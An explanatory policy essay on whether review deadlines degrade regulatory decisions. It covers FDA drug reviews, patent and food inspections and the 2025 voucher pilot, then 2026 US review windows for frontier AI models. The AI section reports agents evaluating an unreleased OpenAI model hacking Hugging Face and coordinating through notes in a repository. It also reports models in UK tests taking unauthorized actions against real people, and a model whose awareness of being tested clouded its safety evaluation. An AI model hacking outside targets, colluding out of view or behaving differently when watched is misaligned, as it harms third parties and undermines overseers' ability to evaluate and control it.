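This is the best evidence in any of these fields that cutting review time causes worse approvals, but the law makes patent examiners unusually prone to granting patents they should refuse. An examiner who can't state a reason for refusal must grant the patent, so a search that ends too early favors the applicant. An FDA reviewer who runs out of time doesn't have to approve the drug. The closest parallel in drug regulation is the rule that lets a company begin a trial after 30 days unless the agency objects.

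### Refusing in haste

Patent examiners also face a deadline, because they have to complete a quota of work every two weeks. In *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives* (2024), Frakes and Wasserman report that examiners used to finish nearly half of their first-round reviews on the last day of the period. Examiners were much more likely to reject an application on that day than on other days, whereas near-deadline drug approvals would suggest that hurried reviews lead to more grants.

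The explanation is that an examiner can reverse a first-round rejection after the applicant replies, but a grant is final. Examiners short of time could therefore issue a poorly supported rejection, get credit toward the quota and examine the application properly later. Applications first reviewed on the last day eventually succeeded about as often as the others, but they took longer. Some examiners may also have kept borderline cases until last to gain time, which would be a form of sorting.

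In 2011 the office added small bonuses, worth up to 0.75% of salary each quarter, for keeping down the average number of days a review took. The number of reviews finished on the last day soon fell by about half, although a chart in NBER's *Deadline Effects on Productivity* (2024) still shows smaller spikes every two weeks. The extra rejections on the last day disappeared. Frakes and Wasserman compared senior examiners, who control when their work counts, with junior ones, who must wait for a supervisor's signature. The reform shortened the senior examiners' reviews without reducing how often their decisions agreed with the European office's.

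This is encouraging for the idea of spreading drug approvals more evenly over time, and it suggests a gentler method than a monthly cap. But the bonus rewards speed every day, and an FDA reviewer who approves a drug too quickly can't correct the mistake in the next round.

### Food inspectors at the end of the day

Inspection reports show how many faults an inspector recorded, whereas drug and patent studies have to infer the quality of a review from what happens later or elsewhere. Ibanez and Toffel, in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analyzed thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors recorded fewer violations the longer they had already spent inspecting that day, and when a visit threatened to keep them past their usual finishing time. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* reports 3.2% fewer violations with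 each further inspection in a day, and 5.1% fewer when the visit might make the inspector get home late.

An inspector near the end of a shift, like a reviewer in the weeks before a goal date, has to finish a job or face consequences for continuing. It is less likely that the cleanest kitchens happen to be inspected last, unless inspectors plan their days that way. However, the effects are much smaller than a doubling, and tiredness may explain part of them.

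Inspectors also recorded more violations when the place they had visited just before had poor or worsening hygiene. Ibanez and Toffel calculate that inspectors would find 11% more violations if this heightened vigilance were twice as strong and the effects of the daily schedule were eliminated. More time alone would therefore increase the number of violations found by less than 11%.

### Seven seconds to decide

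Laboratory experiments offer the most control because the researcher decides at random who has to hurry. A 2007 experiment by Huber and Kunz examined time pressure and "risk defusing", the extra steps people take to make a risky choice safer, such as getting vaccinated before a trip. The idea fits drug review well, since much of a reviewer's work is finding a safer dose or writing a clearer warning. Carpenter and colleagues cited the experiment in their 2012 study of the FDA to support their suggestion that drugs approved just before a deadline get too little time and expertise.

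Most later experiments have instead tested people's willingness to gamble. For *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* (2017), Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues ran four experiments with about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria. In some rounds, participants chose between a certain sum and a 50% chance of a larger one, such as €4 for sure or an even chance of €10. In others, they chose between a certain loss and a gamble on a larger one. Some participants had to answer within seven seconds, and others had to wait seven or 20 seconds before answering.

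| Choice | Share who gambled, hurried | Share who gambled, made to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Possible gains | 61% | 67% |
| Possible losses | 53% | 46% |

Hurried people were thus more cautious about gains and more willing to gamble on losses. But one of the experiments also had a group with no time rule, and its members gambled on losses 45% of the time, the same as the hurried group. Those who had to wait did so 40% of the time. In that experiment, haste made no difference to losses, and having to wait made people more careful. If the same were true of regulators, a holding tank might help even where nobody had rushed, but a result about small sums of money is weak evidence for that.

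Two earlier experiments had different results. In *Tempus fugit*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann found that time pressure had no effect on choices about gains and made people more cautious about losses. According to Kirchler and colleagues, those experiments had only 176 and 95 participants and compared people given four seconds to choose with people given no time limit. The different comparison may explain part of the disagreement, but not why hurry increased caution in one case and had no effect in the other.

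People who miss the time limit can also distort such results. *Risk, Time Pressure, and Selection Effects* describes an argument that some well-known findings about time pressure and cooperation failed to replicate because the original studies excluded about half of their participants for answering too late. Kirchler and colleagues largely avoided this problem because their hurried participants missed at most about 6% of the choices.

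These results are weak evidence about drug reviews. The participants gambled alone with their own small stakes, knew the exact odds and had nothing to look up. An FDA team of doctors, statisticians and chemists spends months estimating the odds, and other people bear the risk. Reviewers have also chosen and trained for work with deadlines, so they may cope with them better than the average participant. Critics of deadlines fear that reviewers won't finish looking for problems, and a choice between two known gambles can't reproduce that search.

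### Rushed approvals and missing refusals

The patent and inspection studies strengthen the case that lack of time can lower the quality of official decisions even when the cases are no harder than usual. They are weaker evidence of how large the effect is for drugs. The excess of roughly 20% in adverse-effect reports for drugs approved in December is much smaller than the near-doubling of safety events that Downing and colleagues found for drugs approved near the goal date. These figures don't directly contradict each other because they count different things, and a single FDA warning may follow thousands of reports.

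The December pattern also complicates the argument for changing formal deadlines. It appears in countries with very different review targets, and the American data begin 12 years before the FDA had any goal dates. If reviewers create their own deadlines, some of the rushing would continue even if goal dates were later.

The studies conflict more sharply over which decisions people make when hurried. Near a quota deadline, patent examiners chose the decision they could later reverse. At the FDA that decision is a refusal, since the company can resubmit. If FDA reviewers did the same, refusals as well as approvals would rise just before the goal date, and the drugs approved then might be the ones reviewers felt surest about. The studies of near-deadline drugs instead found more safety problems, but they included only approved drugs. Dates for the FDA's refusals would show whether reviewers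 under pressure also refuse more drugs, and how often those drugs later win approval on much the same evidence.

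## What FDA reviewers reported, and the one-to-two-month voucher reviews

In surveys in 2002 and 2006, FDA staff described some of what happens inside a review as its goal date approaches, which records of approvals and later warnings can't show. They said where in the process they ran short of time, but they could not say whether this harmed any patients. In 2025 the FDA began trying to review some drugs on much shorter schedules than the ones these reviewers had complained about.

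### Too little time for priority drugs

The head of the FDA's drug center asked the health department's Inspector General to examine how the center managed its reviews. The Inspector General's staff invited an estimated 846 reviewers and managers to complete an anonymous online survey, and 401 (about 47%) did. According to HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA’s Review Process for New Drug Applications* (2003), 58% of respondents thought six months was too short for a priority review, and 25% thought ten months was too short for a standard one. Among respondents who had been at the FDA for at least five years, 40% said the process had become worse at allowing in-depth reviews, mainly for lack of time.

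Unhappy reviewers may have been more likely to reply. But even if everyone who didn't reply was content with six months, the 58% would still make up more than a quarter of the staff invited.

Meetings and poorly organized applications added to the time pressure from deadlines. The drug center held 1,021 formal meetings with companies in fiscal 2001, most of them to advise on drugs still in testing, and a meeting of one common type took between 124 and 543 hours of staff time. Nine in ten respondents said they spent time reorganizing data that companies had submitted in poor order. More staff or better-organized applications would have given reviewers more time even with the same goal dates.

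The Inspector General suggested that the FDA consider adding a month or two to standard reviews and to any review that involved an advisory committee. The 2012 renewal gave new molecular entities about that much extra time, so the complaints from 2002 were about a tighter schedule than today's.

Reviewers felt most rushed on priority drugs, but Downing and colleagues found a lower rate of safety events after the shortest reviews. Unless easier applications explain that result, reviewers may feel rushed without missing much.

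### Labels in the last two weeks

The Inspector General's staff also read the files of all 15 new molecular entities that the drug center approved in fiscal 2001. Companies submitted 27% of their label changes in the last 14 days of the process, and negotiations could continue until the day of approval. Some late negotiation is unavoidable, because reviewers can't settle the warnings until they have studied the data. Companies also bargain hard over the label because it limits what they may say in advertisements.

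If reviewers accept mild wording on a label to finish on time, the FDA may have to add a boxed warning once the drug is on sale. Rushed labels explain withdrawals less well, since companies usually withdraw a drug because of the harm it does rather than the wording of its label.

Eleven of the 15 applications had a major amendment. The FDA approved none of those 11 in the first review cycle, so their last-minute label changes came at the end of a later cycle. This adds to the suspicion that some of the drugs the 2008 and 2012 studies counted as approved away from the deadline were rushed approvals.

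Time pressure may also discourage reviewers from voicing disagreement. The 15 files contained only one documented disagreement, and 21% of survey respondents said the FDA allowed differing scientific opinions to a small extent or not at all. The Inspector General suspected that some reviewers kept quiet for fear of slowing the review. Managers said the goals discouraged advisory committee meetings, which fell from 40 in 1998 to 23 in 2001, although companies also submitted fewer applications.

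The Inspector General reports that 64% of respondents were nevertheless confident in the FDA's decisions on safety, and reviewers said in interviews that they did not believe they were ignoring important data to meet the goals. The *FDA Scientist Survey Summary* from Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) breaks down the same answers further. Only 13% were completely confident that final decisions adequately assessed safety, while 36% were only somewhat confident or not confident at all. The Inspector General had no evidence of a danger to public health but had not looked for any.

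### Why refusing a drug takes longer

In 2006 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit advocacy group, and PEER sent a survey to 5,918 scientists across the FDA, and 997 (17%) replied. *UCS Food and Drug Administration Scientists’ Survey* reports that 19% of respondents in the drug center said they had been pressured to approve a drug despite reservations about its safety, efficacy or quality. The Inspector General had asked almost the same question and found 18%. The similar results slightly ease concern about the low response rate, though people with complaints may have been more likely to answer both surveys.

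In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *UCS Food and Drug Administration Survey*, several scientists in the FDA's drug center wanted less emphasis on deadlines and more on the quality of reviews. They raised the subject themselves in response to an essay question about how to improve the integrity of the agency's work; none of the 38 questions sent to everyone asked about review deadlines. The excerpts can't show how common their view was, because UCS chose which answers to publish.

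One of those answers suggests why a rushed reviewer might lean toward approving a drug, even though a refusal would also meet the goal date. The reviewer said that refusing a drug takes longer because it requires a strong, defensible case, and that a colleague already working long hours to keep up would find it easier to ignore a possible problem. Another reviewer said they had never seen a team receive an award for reviewing a product that the FDA turned down.

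If these accounts are typical, FDA reviewers are more like patent examiners than the formal rules suggest, because time pressure favors the applicant in both jobs. But a third member of the drug center wrote that people were free to give their opinions and did not suffer for disagreeing.

The Union of Concerned Scientists repeated the survey in 2011 and reported progress. The FDA's chief scientist, Jesse Goodman, pointed out that few people had replied to either survey, according to GBH's *FDA scientists feel a little better about where they work* (2012). Because the surveys were anonymous and asked about the job in general, researchers can't check whether drugs whose reviews felt rushed went on to have more safety problems.

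### Decisions in one to two months

On June 17, 2025, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, a pilot program meant to deliver decisions on selected drugs in one to two months. *FDA Commissioner Launches Pilot Program To Speed Review of Certain Drugs* (Florence and Turow, 2025) lists its original priorities as health crises, innovative cures, unmet public health needs and domestic manufacturing. The FDA later added affordability. A drug had to serve at least one of these priorities, and a company could use its voucher only for the application named in it.

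*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) describes several ways the FDA expected to save time. Companies could submit each part of an application as it became ready (rolling review), and they had more contact with FDA staff. After the review team made its recommendation, a council of specialists from several fields discussed it with senior officials. The FDA compared the council to a tumor board, where different kinds of doctors meet to discuss one cancer patient. The standards for approval were the same as for any other drug.

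Rolling review makes the short target less extreme than it looks. If reviewers spend three months on early parts of an application and two months on the rest, the official review may last only two months, even though they have worked on the drug for five. Kate Rawson, an editor at the policy publication Prevision Policy, said the program removed the "administrative dead space" between the end of a trial and the application. Eglovitch (2026), in *DIA*, reports that she compared the program to the FDA's real-time oncology review, which since 2018 has let companies submit cancer trial data early. Saving time this way doesn't require reviewers to check less.

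The council was harder to defend. The FDA said the relevant center kept the final decision, but the Associated Press reported in January 2026 that senior officials voted on approvals and staff reviewers had no vote (*Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil*, Star Tribune). Reviewers also reported pressure to skip steps, partly because some companies had their own interpretation of the timeline. *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*, an Associated Press article published by PBS, adds that reviewers had received little information about how the program worked and that officials were unsure who had the legal authority to sign off on its drugs. These anonymous accounts describe how the reviews were run and don't show that any particular drug was unsafe.

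The selection criteria also did not identify drugs that were easy to review quickly, because a drug's price and the location of its factory do not indicate how complicated its side effects are.

### Twelve approvals

According to Rawson, the FDA had said it would select no more than five drugs. Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026) reports that the agency had awarded 18 vouchers by mid-January 2026. By November it had awarded 22. It had approved 12 of those drugs by then, nine were still in the program, and one was unaccounted for.

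McGovern reports that the program brought several approvals forward by eight months or more. Subtracting eight months from the usual 10 to 12 leaves a review of two to four months. That is close to the one-to-two-month target, but it doesn't show that the FDA routinely met it.

The program also doesn't account for all the speed. The council never vetted two of the most recent approvals, the cholesterol pill Lipfendra and the pancreatic cancer drug Rasonque. The FDA approved Rasonque on a timeline typical for promising cancer drugs under its existing procedures.

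Supporters argue that patients benefit from getting drugs months earlier. In December 2025 Johnson & Johnson received a voucher for a two-drug combination for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The FDA approved the combination a few months later, after it had cut the risk of death by 54% in a late-stage trial, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*. If 100 patients would otherwise die while waiting eight months for such a treatment, earlier approval could save about half of them. The real gain was probably smaller, because both drugs were already on sale separately and some doctors could have combined them.

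Kinnari Patel, who runs the think tank RTW Institute, told BioSpace that reviewing drugs for large unmet needs in one or two months would be "great, full stop". In BioCentury's *Makary's priority pathway charts new territory linking regulatory decisions to national security*, David Ridley, a Duke University health economist who helped design an earlier FDA voucher program, praised Makary's willingness to explore new approaches. The article also notes that the criteria for the new vouchers were not directly related to patient benefit.

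### The critics

Peter Stein led the FDA's Office of New Drugs, which oversees most drug reviews, from 2018 until the Trump administration dismissed him in the staff cuts of April 2025. At a conference in June 2026, he called the two-month timeline "almost like an insult to the FDA reviewers". He argued that a review of several months is reasonable when companies take seven to 12 years to develop a drug, and that two months is too short. Eglovitch reports that Stein also objected to decisions by senior people who might not know much about drug development.

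Stein supported faster review in some cases, calling real-time oncology review an excellent program for cancer drugs but unsuitable for some others. Richard Pazdur, who briefly ran the drug center in 2025, said in Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan* (2026) that the voucher program should aim for efficiency instead of speed. Both objections are compatible with removing idle time, so they conflict with Rawson's account less than they seem to.

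The advocacy group Public Citizen cites research that found a 48% higher rate of safety-related label changes among drugs approved through the FDA's existing expedited pathways. This is weak evidence about the vouchers. Those pathways are often used for drugs that treat serious diseases, and some require less evidence, so the difference may have little to do with the length of the review.

The FDA lost 3,859 employees in 2025 and another 473 in 2026. The 1992 law had also paid for more reviewers, but under the voucher program the FDA promised faster decisions while its staff was shrinking. Work on the selected drugs could therefore have taken time away from other reviews.

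Unlike a goal date, the one-to-two-month target wasn't in the goals letter, so missing it could not damage the FDA's official record on its user-fee goals. The pressure came from the commissioner, whose title was in the program's name, and it eased when he left.

### After Makary

Makary left the FDA in May 2026, and the agency has awarded no vouchers since. It held a public hearing on June 4 and had disbanded the review council by later that month. On November 12, Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the program. According to McGovern, one Reuters source said that FDA leaders had told companies they were not moving forward with the program, and that new voucher applications were not advancing. Career scientists were again overseeing the timelines for the nine remaining drugs.

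The health department disputed this. A spokeswoman, Emily Hilliard, said the pilot was continuing and the FDA was using comments from the hearing to refine it. The next day, *FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice* (Barrie, 2026) still described the pilot as on hold. Both accounts could be true, since the FDA can finish the existing reviews without awarding more vouchers.

It is too early to count safety problems among the approved drugs. The program was less than a year and a half old in November 2026. Among the drugs that Downing and colleagues followed, the first safety event came a median of about four years after approval.

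Waiting will help only to a limited extent because there are so few drugs. About 32% of the products in Downing's study eventually had a safety event. At that rate, about four of 12 drugs would have one. Even if voucher reviews doubled that rate, a standard test against the earlier rate would detect the increase only slightly more than half the time.

The voucher drugs also differ from those in the earlier studies. Some, such as a higher dose of the obesity drug Wegovy, contain ingredients that doctors already know well, so they may cause fewer unexpected safety problems. But the new pills for obesity and high cholesterol may have millions of users, which would make rare side effects easier to detect.

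## Review windows proposed and used for frontier AI models

The FDA's voucher program aimed to decide on drugs in one to two months, and in 2026 the US government chose a similar period for examining new AI models. On May 6, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was considering a mandatory security review of frontier AI models before release and compared it to the FDA's evaluation of drugs, according to Settra's *The Framework Newsletter* (2026). Four weeks later, President Trump signed an order that made the review voluntary and gave the government no power to refuse a model.

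The immediate cause was Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that can find and exploit security flaws in software by itself. Officials wanted to examine such models and fix the weaknesses they revealed before hackers or foreign governments could use them.

### The order of June 2026

Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on June 2, developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The company and the government together choose these partners, who get the model early partly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

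The 30-day window therefore ends on a date the company picks. Suppose a company plans to release a model to its partners on October 1 and to the public on October 15. The government could have it from September 1, 44 days before the public. But if the company finishes late and hands the model over on September 20 without moving either release date, the testers have 11 days before the partners get it. At the FDA, a company that files late gets a later goal date, so the reviewers lose no time.

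Many news reports described the 30 days as ending with the public release. The law firm Fenwick explains in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the public release usually follows the partner phase, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. It also doesn't specify which agency then examines a covered model. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) points out that the order gives no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that had been testing AI models since the Biden administration.

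The testers get access to the model under conditions that protect the company's secrets, but they have no right to require changes or a later release. The order also states that it does not create a licensing or "preclearance" requirement. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that companies need not wait the full month and that nothing keeps a model off the market if the testers haven't finished. Allowing release once the window expires resembles the 30-day rule for starting drug trials, but the FDA can stop a trial with a clinical hold, and the order contains no equivalent.

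### Ninety days, fourteen or thirty

An earlier draft, which Trump was going to sign on May 21, had a 90-day window, but accounts differ on whether that was a minimum or a maximum. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on May 20, describes companies sharing models "at least 90 days" before public release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, describes a window of up to 90 days. Participants could have agreed to a shorter wait only if 90 days was the maximum.

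Some companies wanted a 14-day window, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated they favored the draft's voluntary system, with its 90-day window.

Trump called off the signing hours beforehand, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. The Decoder, drawing on the Washington Post and Politico, reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him to warn that the reviews could slow AI development. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Musk denied this and that Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the cancellation. Sacks also worried that a voluntary system could become mandatory in practice and that future administrations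 might abuse it.

WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that AI companies and Sacks had called a 90-day review window too burdensome for such a fast-moving industry. Senior aides then revived the order, and Trump approved it once he felt enough of the industry would accept 30 days. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with securing the shorter window.

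So the 30 days came out of political bargaining, and none of these accounts connects the figure to an estimate of how long testing takes. The FDA's first review goals also came out of bargaining, but the companies paid for more reviewers in return. The June order charges no fees. It directs the government's personnel office to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists, though not specifically to test models.

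Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window a "minor win" for the tech industry. He thought the order was otherwise much the same as the drafts, and that the fear remained that the voluntary system would become mandatory.

### Export controls and a staggered release

Events later that month gave some support to that fear. About two weeks after the signing, the administration placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this effectively took both models off the market. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before the company made them available again. Simple News Channel's *White House’s Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026) reports that Mark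 Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked why companies could release such models without testing if even this administration saw a security risk.

On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the US administration had asked the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, first to a short list of trusted partners. During this preview, he said, the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that the request came out of conversations with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

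The arrangement for GPT-5.6 differed from the order in nearly every respect. In the remarks that Stan quotes, Altman did not say how long the preview would last. OpenAI launched the model on July 9, 15 days after he spoke to staff. Officials decided who could use the model, which is a much greater power than access for testing. The default was also the opposite of the order's, because customers had to wait until the government approved them. If officials fell behind, the result was delay, as at the FDA.

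OpenAI had received only a request, which it could presumably have refused. But the government had just shown with Anthropic that it could take a model off the market, so it is hard to tell how voluntary any later review window would be.

### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details of the voluntary reviews, and they finished by the August 1 deadline. On August 4 the White House briefed a group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, on the result. CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House had still not published it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) had quoted an official as saying, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them."

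Outsiders know about the framework through people whom officials briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, it keeps the 30-day review and applies to closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define either of these two conditions. Officials from several parts of the government will carry out the reviews, with no single agency in charge.

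Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. A nearly finished model behaves much like the one people will use, so the results will still apply after launch. But if the testers find a serious problem in the third week, the company has only days to fix it without postponing the launch. Testing an earlier version would leave more time for fixes, at the risk that further training would change the model.

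During the review, the models would be in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) takes "employees" to mean the company's own staff. If so, a review would keep a company from using its newest model as well as delay the launch, and companies would have more reason to want a short review.

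Restricting staff would also partly address the danger from models that a company already uses internally, which a review starting a month before release would come too late to prevent. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face. Nolan recounts that OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were evaluating an unreleased model. The agents began leaving notes for each other in an internal software repository, and over time they shared partial exploits and divided up the work.

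The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering adding these models. Nolan points out that the exemption covers the Chinese models that most worry officials in Washington.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign governments would count as trusted partners. According to a September report, Washington wanted to test new models before Britain's AI Security Institute did. If companies kept their launch dates, British testers would have only the time left after the American review.

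### Proposals from Anthropic and Congress

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different kind of waiting period in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company that built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The proposal addresses the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed, but it doesn't require a review before release, so a company could sell the model to customers during the wait.

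In June, Anthropic had already published proposals for reviewing models. Quartz (2026) reports that they would require independent safety testing of the most powerful models and let the government block or delay those that posed catastrophic risks. The company listed four such risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up AI development. The standard for blocking a model was a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

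In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, which set a higher bar for blocking a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill leaves out the fourth risk on the June list, AI that speeds up AI development, which is also the subject of Amodei's later waiting period. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge in Washington, D.C., would make the decision.

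Under this draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine companies and their models. Companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after the assessment ended to report it, so the deadline would not shorten the testing. The reported terms don't require companies to delay a release until the assessment is finished.

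Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says that Anthropic's draft AI bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already is. Anthropic told Politico that the bill represented the proposals it had been advocating since June. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that after the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

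The main bill already before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions no review window before release. The bill would instead require developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed evaluator for continuing assessment. The evaluator could demand unredacted records at any time and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

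Under the bill, the Secretary could then suspend the development, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order, based on preliminary evidence, expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding of imminent risk and expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding. If the Secretary issued a provisional order on March 1 and a final one when it expired on April 15, the suspension would end on July 14 unless the Secretary renewed it. If officials ran out of time, the default would therefore favor the company, but only after they had suspended the model.

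Both bills use similar thresholds for catastrophe and differ mainly in who has to act first. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can restrict a model and then justify the order at a hearing if the developer asks for one. Under Anthropic's draft, the government has to persuade a judge first, and the model would presumably stay available in the meantime.

Neither system could start immediately. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives officials 180 days to write the rules for licensing evaluators, and federal agencies often miss such deadlines.

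California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 do not appear to give a government a set period to test a model before release. These state laws concern published safety plans, independent audits and incident reports. Their deadlines apply to matters such as incident reports, which developers must file within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

| Arrangement | Length | Clock starts | Who tests | What they may demand | Default on expiry |
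|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order and August framework | Up to 30 days | Counted back from the planned release to partners | Several federal agencies | Access to the model | The company may release |
| GPT-5.6 preview | None announced; about two weeks in practice | Not announced | White House offices approved customers | Limits on who gets access | Customers without approval wait |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No window; 72 hours to report an imminent risk | When the assessment ends | Registered evaluators | The government may ask a court to block the model | The model stays available unless a judge acts |
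| FRONTIER Act | No window; suspensions of 45 or 90 days | When the Secretary issues the order | Licensed evaluators | Records at any time; the Secretary may suspend the model | The suspension lapses |

### How long outside testers have had

Companies were giving outside groups early access to models well before the June order, often for less than 30 days. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, April 2025) reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had only days with newer models. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

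METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. It described the evaluation as relatively short, said it had tested the model only with simple supporting software, and expected that more effort would draw out better performance. A rushed test like this is more likely to underestimate a model's abilities than to overestimate them, because testers may miss some of what the model can do.

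Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, received a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in late January 2026, less than two weeks before the release. According to Anthropic's system card, the report a developer publishes on its own and others' tests, Apollo found nothing egregious in preliminary testing. But the model's output often mentioned that it might be in a test, which made its good behavior hard to interpret. Apollo judged that it would need substantial further experiments to learn much, and that these would take significant time to design. Anthropic released the model without a formal assessment from Apollo.

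Questions can also remain open after a launch. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests in which two models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5, first released by June, took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Nolan reports that the researchers still didn't fully understand why the models had turned from the test environment to real targets. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, so the tests don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

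These cases aren't a representative sample, and people are more likely to report a rushed test than an adequate one. Still, they suggest that 30 days would be longer than some testers have had but shorter than the two months it took to discover some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities.

### Objections to longer and shorter windows

Trump objected to the May draft on the grounds that delay would help China. The length of a delay matters more when only some developers face it, and the framework exempts open-weight models, including the Chinese models closest to the American frontier. A 90-day review would hold back American closed models for up to two months longer than the current review, without delaying those Chinese models. This is a reason to worry about both long review windows and the exemption.

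Smaller companies fear instead that customers will come to prefer models the government has reviewed. The framework seems likely to leave out many of these companies because their models are less advanced, which would spare them the delay. Some developers of open models told Nolan they didn't know whether they could submit a model. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest companies. Publishing it would address part of the smaller companies' complaint, however long the review takes.

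Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Trahan also objected to the secrecy, but she wanted a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI in public. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the country couldn't regulate its most important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

Sacks described Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry or its largest companies shape regulation to suit themselves. A wait of 60 to 90 days is easier for large companies, which have other models to sell in the meantime. Yet the plan would apply most directly to companies like Anthropic that build the strongest models. The critics of Anthropic's October draft also accused the company of serving its own business interests, but their complaint was that the rules were too weak. Anthropic has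 an interest in both debates, so its support for a rule is poor evidence about whether the rule is too strict or too lenient.

One practical argument against a very short window is that it leaves little time to fix what testers find. WIRED describes the 30 days as time for officials to find vulnerabilities and address them. Some companies wanted 14 days. If testers took ten of those days to discover that a model could break into a widely used program, four would remain for the program's makers to write a patch and for hospitals and banks to install it. The partner phase that follows could add some time, but the order sets no minimum length for that phase either.

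## What the drug evidence implies for AI review windows

Drugs approved just before a deadline may be less safe, and short, fixed windows for testing frontier AI models could similarly let more unsafe models through. For this to happen, the deadline has to put pressure on the testers, the pressure has to make their work worse, and the worse work has to affect which models are released or how safe they are. A shorter window also has to do more damage than a longer one. The drug evidence supports the earlier steps in this argument better than the later ones.

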